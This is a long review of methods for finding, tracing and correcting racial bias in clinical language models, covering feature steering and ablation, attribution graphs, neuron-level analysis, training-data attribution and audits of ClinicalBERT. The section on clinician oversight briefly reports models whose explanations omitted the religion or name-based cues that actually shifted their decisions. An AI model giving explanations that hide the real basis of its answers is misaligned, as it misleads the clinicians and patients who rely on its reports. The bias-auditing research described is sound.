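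$$z'_r=z_r+\alpha\,z_{\max}$$

The decoder turns the altered features back into an activation, and the model continues from there. For comparison, the researchers also steered with a feature for white patients. The table gives the results for 500 accounts.

| | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in "yes" answers, Black feature raised | +51 points | +80 points |
| Change in "yes" answers, white feature raised | −1 point | +9 points |
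| Outputs calling the patient Black, Black feature raised | 100% | 78% |
| Outputs calling the patient white, white feature raised | 80% | 100% |

In the paper's example, the smaller model at first answered that the note did not mention race and that the patient was not at risk. After steering, it described the patient as African American and at risk, citing stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. None of the explanations from either model named race as a reason.

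Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering factor $\alpha$ on 100 other accounts by dividing the rate of "yes" answers by perplexity, which favoured values that made the model predict belligerence while still writing fluent text. The 51- and 80-point effects therefore show how far the feature can push the answer, not how much more often these models would predict belligerence for a real patient whose note says "Black".

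The prompt also called for the answer before the explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models that reason at length before deciding.

### Race or violence

Ahsan and Wallace conclude that making a patient "more Black" inside the model raises the predicted risk of belligerence. But the feature they used to do this is also active on mentions of gunshot wounds, incarceration and trouble with the police. Steering adds the feature's whole direction to the activation, and that direction may carry information about violence as well as race. The model could then predict belligerence because the altered activation resembles one from a note about a violent incident, even if race had no effect of its own.

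Both explanations are consistent with the comparison with the white feature. It shows that steering with just any racial feature doesn't produce the effect, but nobody reported that the white feature was active on violence. The two features were also poorly matched. The researchers could not find a feature in the middle layers that responded only to white people, because the candidates were also active on phrases such as "white blood cell", so they used later layers. In the larger model, they also used a steering factor 15 times as large. The table slightly favours the violence explanation. In the larger model, "yes" answers rose by 80 points although only 78% of the outputs called the patient Black, so at least a few answers must have changed without that description.

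Further experiments could tell these explanations apart. Ahsan and Wallace identified other race features, including one for the word "African" used to describe ethnicity. If race is responsible, raising any of these that are not active on violence should still increase predictions of belligerence. Researchers could also raise a violence feature that is not active on race, or hold the violence features at their original values while steering with the race feature. The simplest test would be a counterfactual audit of the same accounts.

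*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should routinely test an explanation against specific alternatives like these. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper warns that sparse autoencoders, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained parameters.

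The violence explanation wouldn't make the finding harmless. If the word "Black" activates the same feature as a gunshot wound, then stating a patient's race might make the model somewhat more likely to predict violence. The size of this effect depends on how active the feature becomes without steering and how much later layers use it. Removing the feature provides the best evidence of how large the effect is.

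### Removing the race features

Ahsan and Wallace first had the models invent patients with conditions that strongly activated the race feature. They generated 500 short case descriptions for each condition, then repeated this with the feature set to zero (ablation). They also tried adding a prompt sentence telling the model to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

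| Condition | Model | Original | With instruction | Feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation lowered the share by an average of 34 percentage points, compared with 18 for the instruction. The study treats a lower share as better, which is reasonable when the model starts at 99%. However, the share should not fall to zero, because fibroids and high blood pressure in pregnancy are more common among Black women. Only a comparison with the real frequency of each condition would show whether either method corrected the models or overcorrected them.

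The next tests were closer to clinical work. The models read an account of a real patient's hospital stay and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of the three conditions, or read a Q-Pain case and decided whether to offer pain relief. The accounts averaged about 390 to 770 tokens, while the prompts for the invented patients were one line long. Each case had a Black and a white version. The racial gap in the table is the logit difference between "yes" and "no" for the Black patient minus the same difference for the white patient.

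| Task | Model | Racial gap before ablation | Reduction in yes–no logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 0.18 | 1.1% |
| Pain relief | 2B | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain relief | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

All five gaps were statistically significant. For fibroids, a gap of 0.51 means the odds of "yes" were about 1.7 times as high for the Black patient. On pain relief, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients.

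To reduce the gaps, Ahsan and Wallace removed every feature they could connect with race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. This hardly affected the answers. However, the last column measures the change in the model's overall preference for "yes" or "no", not in the racial gap, and a small change in the first can accompany a large change in the second. If the logit difference were 10.5 for a Black patient and 10 for a white one, lowering only the first by 2.9% would remove about 0.3 of the 0.5 gap.

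The gaps are more direct evidence that ablation failed. It reduced the gap by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy, and left the other three unchanged. Removing race features from five layers at once worked no better. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tasks. In the fifth, cocaine abuse, the instruction overcorrected and made the model more likely to answer "yes" for white patients. A similar instruction had made some models' answers less stable in Young and Matthews's triage audit.

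Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is concentrated in a few features when a model generates a patient, but is more dispersed and mixed with clinical concepts when it processes a long record. This would help explain why Karvonen and Marks, who edited every layer, had more success with résumés. It would also make bias harder to remove from a clinical model. If a feature for high blood pressure in pregnancy carries some of the information about race, removing it could impair diagnosis, while keeping it would leave some of the bias in place.

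### Better at finding than at fixing

Results outside medicine are similar. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues in which classifiers trained on an autoencoder's features did no better, across 113 classification tasks, than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. This is not surprising, because the reconstructed activation can't contain more information than the original. In another evaluation, prompting and fine-tuning were both better than autoencoder features at making a model's output include a chosen concept. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

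Peng and colleagues argue that these evaluations tested autoencoders for the wrong use. A researcher who already knows which concept matters has simpler ways to detect or change it. Autoencoders are more valuable when the relevant concept is unknown, because they produce a list of candidates. The Gemma-2 experiments fit this argument quite well. The autoencoder revealed an association between race and incarceration that the researchers had not specified, but a one-sentence instruction was better at reducing the effect of race on most of the clinical tasks.

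In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. They trained an autoencoder to turn the 4,096 numbers at each position in the model's middle layer into 16,384 features, with an average of 256 active at a time. They then used GPT-4o to label nearly every feature and scored how well each label predicted when its feature would be active.

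Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75 out of 1, and 46% scored below 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The best labels were often specific. One feature responded to the placement or removal of chest tubes, and another to "however" when it introduced a finding that might need investigation. Bouzid and colleagues point out that most earlier studies scored only selected features, so it is hard to say whether 1.8% is unusually low.

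They then steered MAIRA-2 with some of the best-labelled features on 7,906 X-ray studies, and had a language model judge the changes in the reports. For every feature, at most 11.3% of reports changed only in the intended way. About 35% did not change at all, and many others changed in ways unrelated to the label. When the researchers increased a feature for notifying doctors of findings by telephone, one report now included a small collapsed lung and fluid around the other lung.

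Bouzid and colleagues were not studying bias, but these side effects matter to anyone who hopes to remove it by editing features. An edit meant to make MAIRA-2 ignore a patient's sex could add or delete a finding, and a test that measured only the difference between the sexes would miss an error that affected both equally. The autoencoder was also ill-suited to detecting visual signs of a patient's group. MAIRA-2 represents each image with 1,369 tokens, of which they kept only the last, and GPT-4o wrote the labels from text alone, without the images.

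### From symptoms to a diagnosis to a question

Attribution graphs show how one active feature leads to another, which a list of active features doesn't. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. The nodes are mostly features, and the links show how strongly one feature raises or lowers another for a particular prompt.

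Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a replacement for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, which computes similar outputs from features that people can more easily interpret. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Because the replacement doesn't reproduce the MLPs' outputs exactly, the graph also includes error nodes, which represent the difference. They then delete the nodes and links that contribute little, and manually group features with related meanings.

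In the medical case, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. Claude has to name one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its most likely answer is visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a pregnancy complication. Although the word "preeclampsia" does not appear in the prompt, several features that normally respond to discussions of the condition are active before Claude answers.

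According to the graph, features for the pregnancy and the symptoms activated the preeclampsia features, which then activated features for further signs of the disease. Pregnancy had the strongest influence, followed by blood pressure. A weaker path led to features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which could also explain the abdominal pain.

Since the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude itself by suppressing the preeclampsia features. The features for other signs of preeclampsia became less active, and Claude's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder disease. This is fairly good evidence that Claude represented a diagnosis internally and used it to choose the question. The new answer also made medical sense, which would be unlikely if suppressing the features had merely disrupted the model.

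The researchers call this a single, brief case study with textbook symptoms and say that it doesn't justify relying on a model's medical answers without an expert. Across all subjects, their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and they capture only a small fraction of what the model computes.

Another of their medical examples was much less clear. A 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Claude chose to ask about chest pain. Features for a heart attack and related conditions contributed to that choice, but the listed symptoms only weakly explained why those features were active. A doctor would want to know whether the man's age or sex had activated them, but this graph couldn't show that.

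None of these cases tested for bias, because the researchers did not change a patient's group and compare the graphs. Testing the forearm note would mean drawing one graph for the white patient and another for the Black patient, finding the features that differ, and suppressing them to see whether the gap in morphine closes. This test could still miss an effect of race, because the method treats the original model's attention weights as fixed and doesn't explain why attention took information from one word and not another. If the word "Black" made the model pay less attention to "8 out of 10", the graph might show a weaker influence from pain without revealing that race was the reason.

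### Neurons or features

Researchers disagree about whether they need to train a second network. The simplest alternative is to study the model's own neurons, the individual pattern detectors inside each MLP. Many researchers gave up on this approach because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share them.

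Several studies in 2026 challenged this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and traced circuits through the neurons directly. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its main examples of superposition. He estimated that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job when their positive and negative activations are counted separately. He calls this figure preliminary and says it depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model.

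In November, his colleagues at the company Goodfire published more detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied a model that sends each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those sub-networks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Using short written descriptions of the neurons, another model could tell passages that activated them from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

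Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by looking at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and a question about the Gospels, but it added "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Changing a fact still usually meant changing many neurons, though most of them represented something related to it.

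Critics have questioned how much easier this makes the work. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more in total, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. In the largest model, a 40-token note would involve more than 11 million neuron activations, though an auditor could start with those that differ between the two versions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques would work on commercial models with unpublished designs.

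One clear advantage of using neurons to detect bias is that they are part of the model, so an explanation based on them doesn't depend on how well a second network copies the model. Neurons may also be practical. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. However, neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

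Studying neurons instead of features would not remove the ambiguity in Ahsan and Wallace's experiment. A neuron could be active on both "African-American" and "incarceration", as their feature was, and researchers would still need to find out which of the two affected the answer. Cammarata's way of counting a neuron's jobs could make such a neuron easier to overlook. He allows one main job to have small, related offshoots, such as when a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. In text that often mentions Black people together with prison, the two might look related in the same way, and a researcher could record the neuron as having a single, easily understood job even though the link between its two meanings is the stereotype an auditor needs to find.

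## Tracing bias to training data and parameter updates

An auditor who found a neuron that responds to both "African-American" and "incarceration" would still not know how the model learned that link. A developer would want to know, because the remedy might be to change the medical records, the internet text or people's ratings of the model's answers. Since a model learns only through parameter updates, a log of the updates may seem enough to explain the bias.

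A log of every parameter change during training would be almost useless to an auditor. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, studied several open language models, including OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. By their figures, its pre-training took about 1.9 million updates, so a complete log would list nearly two quadrillion small changes. Each change comes from a batch of mostly unrelated texts. Each parameter also affects many behaviours, so an update that made "acetaminophen" more likely after "Black" may have changed the model's grammar as well. An auditor would learn more from knowing which texts produced the bias, when it appeared in training, and what changed inside the model then.

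### From one update to an influence estimate

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. TracIn estimates how much a training example $z$ contributed to a model's output on another example $z'$. In the forearm case, $z$ might be an old hospital record, and $z'$ the Black patient's note followed by "acetaminophen". The contribution is the total amount the loss on $z'$ falls when the model trains on $z$. A lower loss means the model gives "acetaminophen" a higher probability.

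If an update is small, the gradient gives a good approximation of the new loss:

$$L(z',\theta_{t+1})\approx L(z',\theta_t)+\nabla L(z',\theta_t)\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)$$

Under gradient descent, training on $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$. Substituting this for the last bracket gives the fall in loss:

$$L(z',\theta_t)-L(z',\theta_{t+1})\approx\eta\,\nabla L(z',\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

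The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients and adding the results. TracIn sums these amounts over every update that used $z$.

A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, can illustrate this. Let its score for acetaminophen be $a$ for a white patient with a fracture and $a+b$ for a Black patient with the same injury, so that $b$ is the racial gap. The probability of acetaminophen is $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, and the only other drug is morphine. Both parameters start at 0, which gives each drug a probability of 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. For the Black patient's note followed by "acetaminophen", the gradient is (−0.5, −0.5). The table shows what happens if the model's next update uses one of three records.

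| Training record | Gradient | Estimated influence on the Black patient's answer | Change in racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patient got acetaminophen | (−0.5, −0.5) | +0.050 | +0.05 |
| White patient got acetaminophen | (−0.5, 0) | +0.025 | 0 |
| White patient got morphine | (0.5, 0) | −0.025 | 0 |

For the Black patient's record, the estimate is 0.1 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.05. The update raises both parameters to 0.05 and lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.644, a drop of 0.049, so the estimate is nearly right.

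The record of the white patient who got acetaminophen also has a positive influence because it makes the drug more likely for everyone with a fracture, but it doesn't change the racial gap. An auditor who traced only the Black patient's answer would therefore collect many records that have nothing to do with race. It would be better to trace the difference between the scores for the two versions of the note, using the gradient of that difference in place of the gradient of the loss on $z'$.

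The exact method is impractical because it requires replaying the whole of training. Garima and colleagues instead use $k$ checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that developers save at intervals:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta_{t_i})$$

This version loses some accuracy, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, because the parameters at a checkpoint differ from those at the moment the model trained on $z$. Late checkpoints also tend to be less informative than those from periods when the loss was falling quickly, because the loss levels off and the gradients shrink late in training.

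The derivation also assumes that the model trains on one example at a time with plain gradient descent. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls this unrealistic because it would be far too slow. Real training uses batches and optimisers such as Adam, which change the formula.

Garima and colleagues tested the checkpoint version on an image classifier after giving 10% of the training images wrong labels. They ranked the images by how much each one influenced its own loss. This influence should be high for a mislabelled image because nothing else in the data supports its label. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for two rival methods. But biased medical records may be much harder to find this way, because a record of a Black patient who got too little pain relief may resemble thousands of others,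 while a wrong label is an exception.

### Estimating what would happen without a record

Influence functions estimate how the model would differ if a record had counted for slightly more or less in training. Koh and Liang brought them to wide attention in machine learning in 2017. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, give the score of a training document $d$ for a query $q$ as

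$$\tau(d,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}\nabla L(d)$$

Without $H^{-1}$, this would be the same product of gradients that TracIn uses. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how quickly each entry of the loss gradient changes with each parameter. Its inverse gives more weight to parameters that the rest of the training data constrains only weakly.

In the two-parameter model, suppose thousands of records mention fractures but few mention race. The Hessian might then be diagonal, with 1 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$, so its inverse would have 1 and 10. With the same gradients as before, the record of the Black patient who got acetaminophen scores 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75, while that of the white patient who got the same drug scores 0.25. The ratio is 11 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 under TracIn. When few records mention race, each one can have a large effect on how the model treats it.

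The Hessian for a model with a billion parameters would have $10^{18}$ entries, making it too large to store or invert. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to large language models by approximating the Hessian with EK-FAC, which handles each layer separately and so ignores interactions between layers. Influence functions also assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but Garima and colleagues object that modern models rarely get close to one.

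They raise another objection that is especially relevant to bias. If the training data contains many near-copies of a text, removing one barely changes the output, even though together they may be responsible for it. Ten thousand records of undertreated fractures could each have an influence close to zero. An auditor would probably do better to estimate the influence of whole groups of records, such as all those from one hospital.

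### Tests against known sources and retraining

Yu and colleagues tested attribution methods by fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents supported each one. They asked the model about a fact that $N$ documents supported and checked how many of those documents were among the method's top $N$. In one of the two tasks, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the supporting documents when each fact had one, but less than 10% when each fact had 50. The share found by another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. In the other task, no gradient-based method found more than 32%.

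They attribute much of the failure to averaging, since only a few words in a document state the fact and the usual score averages them with all the others. The usual loss makes this worse because its gradient for a word contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to that word. Once the model predicts a word with 99% confidence, the factor is only 0.01, so the words it has learned best contribute almost nothing to the score. A well-learned stereotype would presumably be hard to trace for the same reason. Removing that factor and scoring only the ten most influential words in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

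These tests show whether a method finds documents that state a fact. To show that the documents caused the output, researchers have to remove them and train the model again. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes such retraining as the ground-truth definition of influence, though it takes a lot of computation. Yu and colleagues ran this test with an existing set of factual questions. When they removed the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest, accuracy fell by 30% with the standard score and 46% with the corrected one. For TRAK, the figures were 8% and 40%. The corrected scores therefore identified documents that had more effect on accuracy, but the model could still answer many of the questions without them.

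Researchers can now apply attribution to much larger models. *LoRIF* (2026) reports results for OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B. Another language model rated the relevance of the top-ranked training example for each of 1,000 random queries per model, from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical). The average was 3.04 for OLMo-3-7B and 2.91 for Apertus-70B. Mid-scale ratings may be enough to give an auditor a lead, but they don't show that the training example influenced the model's output.

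If an auditor already suspects a pattern in the data, changing that pattern and retraining the model is more convincing than any estimate of the pattern's effect. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did this for gender bias outside medicine. They gave OLMo 2 models sentences about two people with different jobs and asked which of them "he" or "she" referred to. The models did better when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the job. The researchers then found the training documents that mentioned the affected jobs, swapped the stereotyped pronouns for the opposite ones, and repeated a short stretch of early training. The bias shrank in both the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models.

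This is good evidence that pronouns in those documents contributed to the bias, though it doesn't show that the improvement would have lasted to the end of training. Runs with identical data and starting points gave different results, so the researchers ran each version three times. In another experiment, they took one stretch of training and removed every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". The models still did 31 to 67 percentage points better than a simple baseline on questions about those facts, so the most obvious documents were only part of the reason the models could answer them.

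A medical version could swap "Black" and "white" in records that describe pain treatment, retrain the model, and check whether the gap in morphine rates closes.

### Diseases and groups in training text

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) looked for a link between medical bias and training data without retraining any models. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared within 250 tokens of words for racial groups and genders in The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text. They then measured how likely models trained only on The Pile rated sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America". For each disease, they got one ranking of the groups from the text and another from each model. For 15 diseases, they could also rank the groups by actual US prevalence.

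The models' rankings had almost no correlation with actual prevalence. They matched the text better, particularly for gender, but the top racial group in the model often differed from the top group in the text. The models ranked Hispanic people second from bottom for nearly every disease, whereas the text ranked Indigenous people there for 86 of the 89 diseases. The study therefore provides only weak evidence that the models learned their racial associations from these pairings.

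The comparison with real prevalence is also a problem because the official figures are rates within each group, while a sentence about who the patients "usually" are depends on each group's share of all patients. In a town with 6,000 white and 100 Indigenous residents, a disease that affects 10% of the white residents and 15% of the Indigenous residents has 600 white patients and 15 Indigenous patients. A model that said patients with the disease are usually white would be right, but Cross-Care would count this as a mismatch. The result for gender is more convincing, because the numbers of men and women are similar.

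The counts themselves are crude. Chen and colleagues could not separate "white" as a race from "white" in "white blood cells", because doing so for the whole collection would have taken too much computing power. Raw counts also depend on how common each word is. Yahia and colleagues used pointwise mutual information instead, which corrects for this:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(u,v)=\log\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

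The association score for the words $u$ and $v$ is positive if they appear together more often than chance would predict. In non-medical tests, models tended to prefer a stereotyped sentence more strongly when its words were more strongly associated in the training text. This correlation was absent at the start of training but significant from update 2,000 onwards. Chen and colleagues might have found a closer match for race with a similar correction for chance.

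Training text can also contain false medical claims, which are a separate problem from how often words appear together. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) found in *How does my language model understand clinical text?* that a "non-negligible portion" of documents in major training collections support disputed claims, which models can repeat. If a model wrote the false claim that Black patients tolerate pain better, an auditor could search the data for that statement, which would be much simpler than tracing a small difference in prescribing.

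### Does ClinicalBERT amplify bias?

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) compared ClinicalBERT's demographic associations with word frequencies in hospital notes. ClinicalBERT is a version of BERT with further training on MIMIC-III hospital notes. It fills in missing words and doesn't draft text. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black male", and measured the probability of words such as "refused", "agitated" and "requested". The audit then compared how much each word's probability differed from its probability with "white male" against how often the word appeared in the notes of patients of each race.

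In 21 of 32 significant findings (65.6%), the difference between groups in the model's output had the opposite sign from the difference in the notes. For example, "refused" was about twice as common in Black patients' notes as in white patients' notes, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men. Soetan concludes that most of the bias comes from amplification by the model rather than from its training data, and that rebalancing the data is therefore unlikely to be enough.

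The comparison doesn't support this conclusion. The audit uses "amplification" for cases where the model reverses a difference in the data, but the term normally means that the model exaggerates one. If the notes used "refused" twice as often for Black patients and the model made it ten times as likely, the audit would classify the finding as a reflection of the data, because both differences have the same sign.

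The samples also seem very small, although MIMIC-III covers more than 40,000 people. Every published rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 tokens, which fits a sample of about 2,100 tokens. The other rates fit samples of about 2,400 tokens for Hispanic patients, 13,000 for Black patients and 89,000 for white patients. The table shows what these sample sizes imply for "agitated".

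| Patients | Rate per 10,000 tokens | Implied mentions | Model's probability compared with white men | Change that would reverse the classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.38 | 39 | | |
| Black | 4.62 | 6 | Lower for men and women | One mention fewer |
| Hispanic | 4.17 | 1 | Higher for men | One mention more |
| Asian | 0.00 | 0 | Higher for men | One mention more |

All four findings for this word count as contradictions, and a single mention could reverse each of them. The paper lists only 17 of the 32 significant findings. Going by its published rates, 13 of these are contradictions, and a single mention could reverse seven of the 13. Some rates also conflict within the paper, which reports "compliance" as more common in Black patients' notes in one place and in white patients' notes in another.

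Larger samples would not solve every problem, because Soetan grouped the notes by the race in the patient's hospital record, while the model responded to a race stated in the sentence. Ahsan and Wallace found that MIMIC-III discharge summaries seldom mention race, so ClinicalBERT had few chances to learn from them which words go with "Black." It may instead have learned those associations, and so the bias, from the general text that BERT had already trained on, which the audit didn't examine.

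The audit is still evidence that ClinicalBERT's predictions change with the patient's description. To find the source of these changes, a researcher could run the same sentences through BERT before and after its training on the MIMIC-III hospital notes. A difference already present in the original BERT could not have come from those notes.

### When bias appears and whether later training removes it

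Yahia and colleagues made this kind of comparison across more than 780 checkpoints from several model families. Their tests, which were not medical, measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite, such as a sentence calling Italians lazy versus one calling them diligent. In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 130,000 updates, or 6.8% of pre-training, while the model was learning basic language skills. It then stayed fairly stable through the later stages, including fine-tuning and preference training.

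The researchers also used activation patching to see what later training had changed inside three models. They disrupted the word for the group, such as "Italy", then restored activations one position and layer at a time to see which brought the stereotyped preference back. Activations from before and after the later training restored the preference about equally well, even when moved from one version of the model to the other. The later training apparently left the internal basis of the bias largely unchanged.

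Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to intervene during pre-training to remove bias effectively. But they studied models whose later training was not specifically designed to reduce these biases, so they can't rule out that targeted training would work. A model's preference between two sentences may also differ from what it does when someone asks it for advice, so a test of sentence preferences could miss an effect like the small shifts in favour of Black patients in Young and Matthews's pain audit, which may come from later training.

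Evidence on how later training affects medical bias is mixed. Chen and colleagues compared versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Ordinary fine-tuning and DPO, a form of preference training, left the ranking of racial groups almost unchanged. The chat version, which used reinforcement learning from human ratings, and Meditron, which had further training on medical text, both changed it noticeably. None of the versions moved closer to actual disease prevalence. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) cites other work showing that medical training doesn't reliably reduce bias.

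*Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* (2024) proposes preference training that directly targets bias, with a stronger "teacher" model providing the reference answers. It acknowledges that fair preference data is difficult to construct. If the teacher treated Black and white patients differently, the student could learn to do the same.

A developer can find which training stage introduced a bias by repeating a counterfactual audit after each stage. If the morphine gap in the forearm case were 5 points before medical fine-tuning and 30 points after it, the developer should examine the fine-tuning data first. The developer should also repeat the training with different random seeds, because chance can have a large effect. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in their seed and found that overall bias on one test varied by about 4 percentage points, but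 bias about physical appearance varied by 19.

Changing the data can also have inconsistent effects. In the same study, removing Reddit from one collection of training text reduced gender bias on both tests, but raised racial bias on one and lowered it on the other. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues, 2025) compared medical text with general web text by training three model designs on each of three collections, using 89 billion tokens each time. The researchers set out to compare how the models prescribed opioids to different groups, but also tested the tone of their writing about people in general. The models trained on medical text showed no significant change in tone for either gender compared with Wikipedia, while some of the others did. Training every design on every collection separates the effect of the data from that of the model better than comparing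 finished products would, but with only one model for each combination, some of the differences may be due to chance.

### Missing data, private records and lost checkpoints

Most of this work depends on materials that commercial developers don't publish. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) notes that these developers rarely disclose their training data, so it compares GPT-4's outputs with associations in datasets that language-model developers often use. Those datasets may differ from GPT-4's own training data. Chen and colleagues left out models available only through a company's service because most of those services don't provide the raw scores the study needed.

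Researchers can't always share medical data, even when they want to. Maslenkova and colleagues released only part of their collection of medical text because some articles' licences allowed commercial use but not redistribution. Patient records are harder to share because they are confidential. An outside auditor might learn that a biased answer came from a particular hospital's records but have no right to read them.

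To repeat part of a model's training, researchers need the data in its original order, the checkpoints and the optimiser state. Nadkarni and colleagues chose OLMo because its developers had released all of these, but the checkpoints were too far apart for some of their experiments. They therefore retrained the smaller model from the beginning for 10,000 updates and saved a copy every 500. Yahia and colleagues also had too few checkpoints. The main run of OLMo 2 1B had only six from its first 30,000 updates, when much of the bias was emerging, so they had to use an additional early run that the developers had released.

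A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own records can't trace what the model learned in pre-training, but it has the fine-tuning data and can save as many checkpoints as it likes. If an audit finds a larger racial gap after fine-tuning, the hospital can remove or edit the records it suspects, repeat the fine-tuning several times, and measure the gap again.

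## Whether explanations help clinicians notice a biased model

Finding out how a model learned a bias is work for developers and researchers. Many proposals for explainable AI rely instead on the doctor treating the patient, who would see an explanation beside each recommendation and decide whether to trust it. This can correct a biased answer only if the explanation contains a sign of the bias and the doctor acts on that sign. Leaving aside corrections that the doctor makes for other reasons,

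$$P(\text{corrected})=P(\text{sign shown})\times P(\text{doctor acts}\mid\text{sign shown})$$

Explanations can fail to mention the bias behind a decision. In the loan test by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions. If readers acted on half of those mentions, they would correct about 6% of the changed decisions. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) audited seven language models that recommend doctors to patients and found small preferences for names that suggested a woman or a member of a minority, which the models' explanations never disclosed.

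### Heat maps that highlighted the wrong place

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the second factor in a trial published in *JAMA* in December 2023. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 American states. The AI was an image classifier that displayed heat maps on chest X-rays, not a generative model.

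Each participant received nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely the patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The first two cases came without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers deliberately biased the model in three of the six AI cases. They randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

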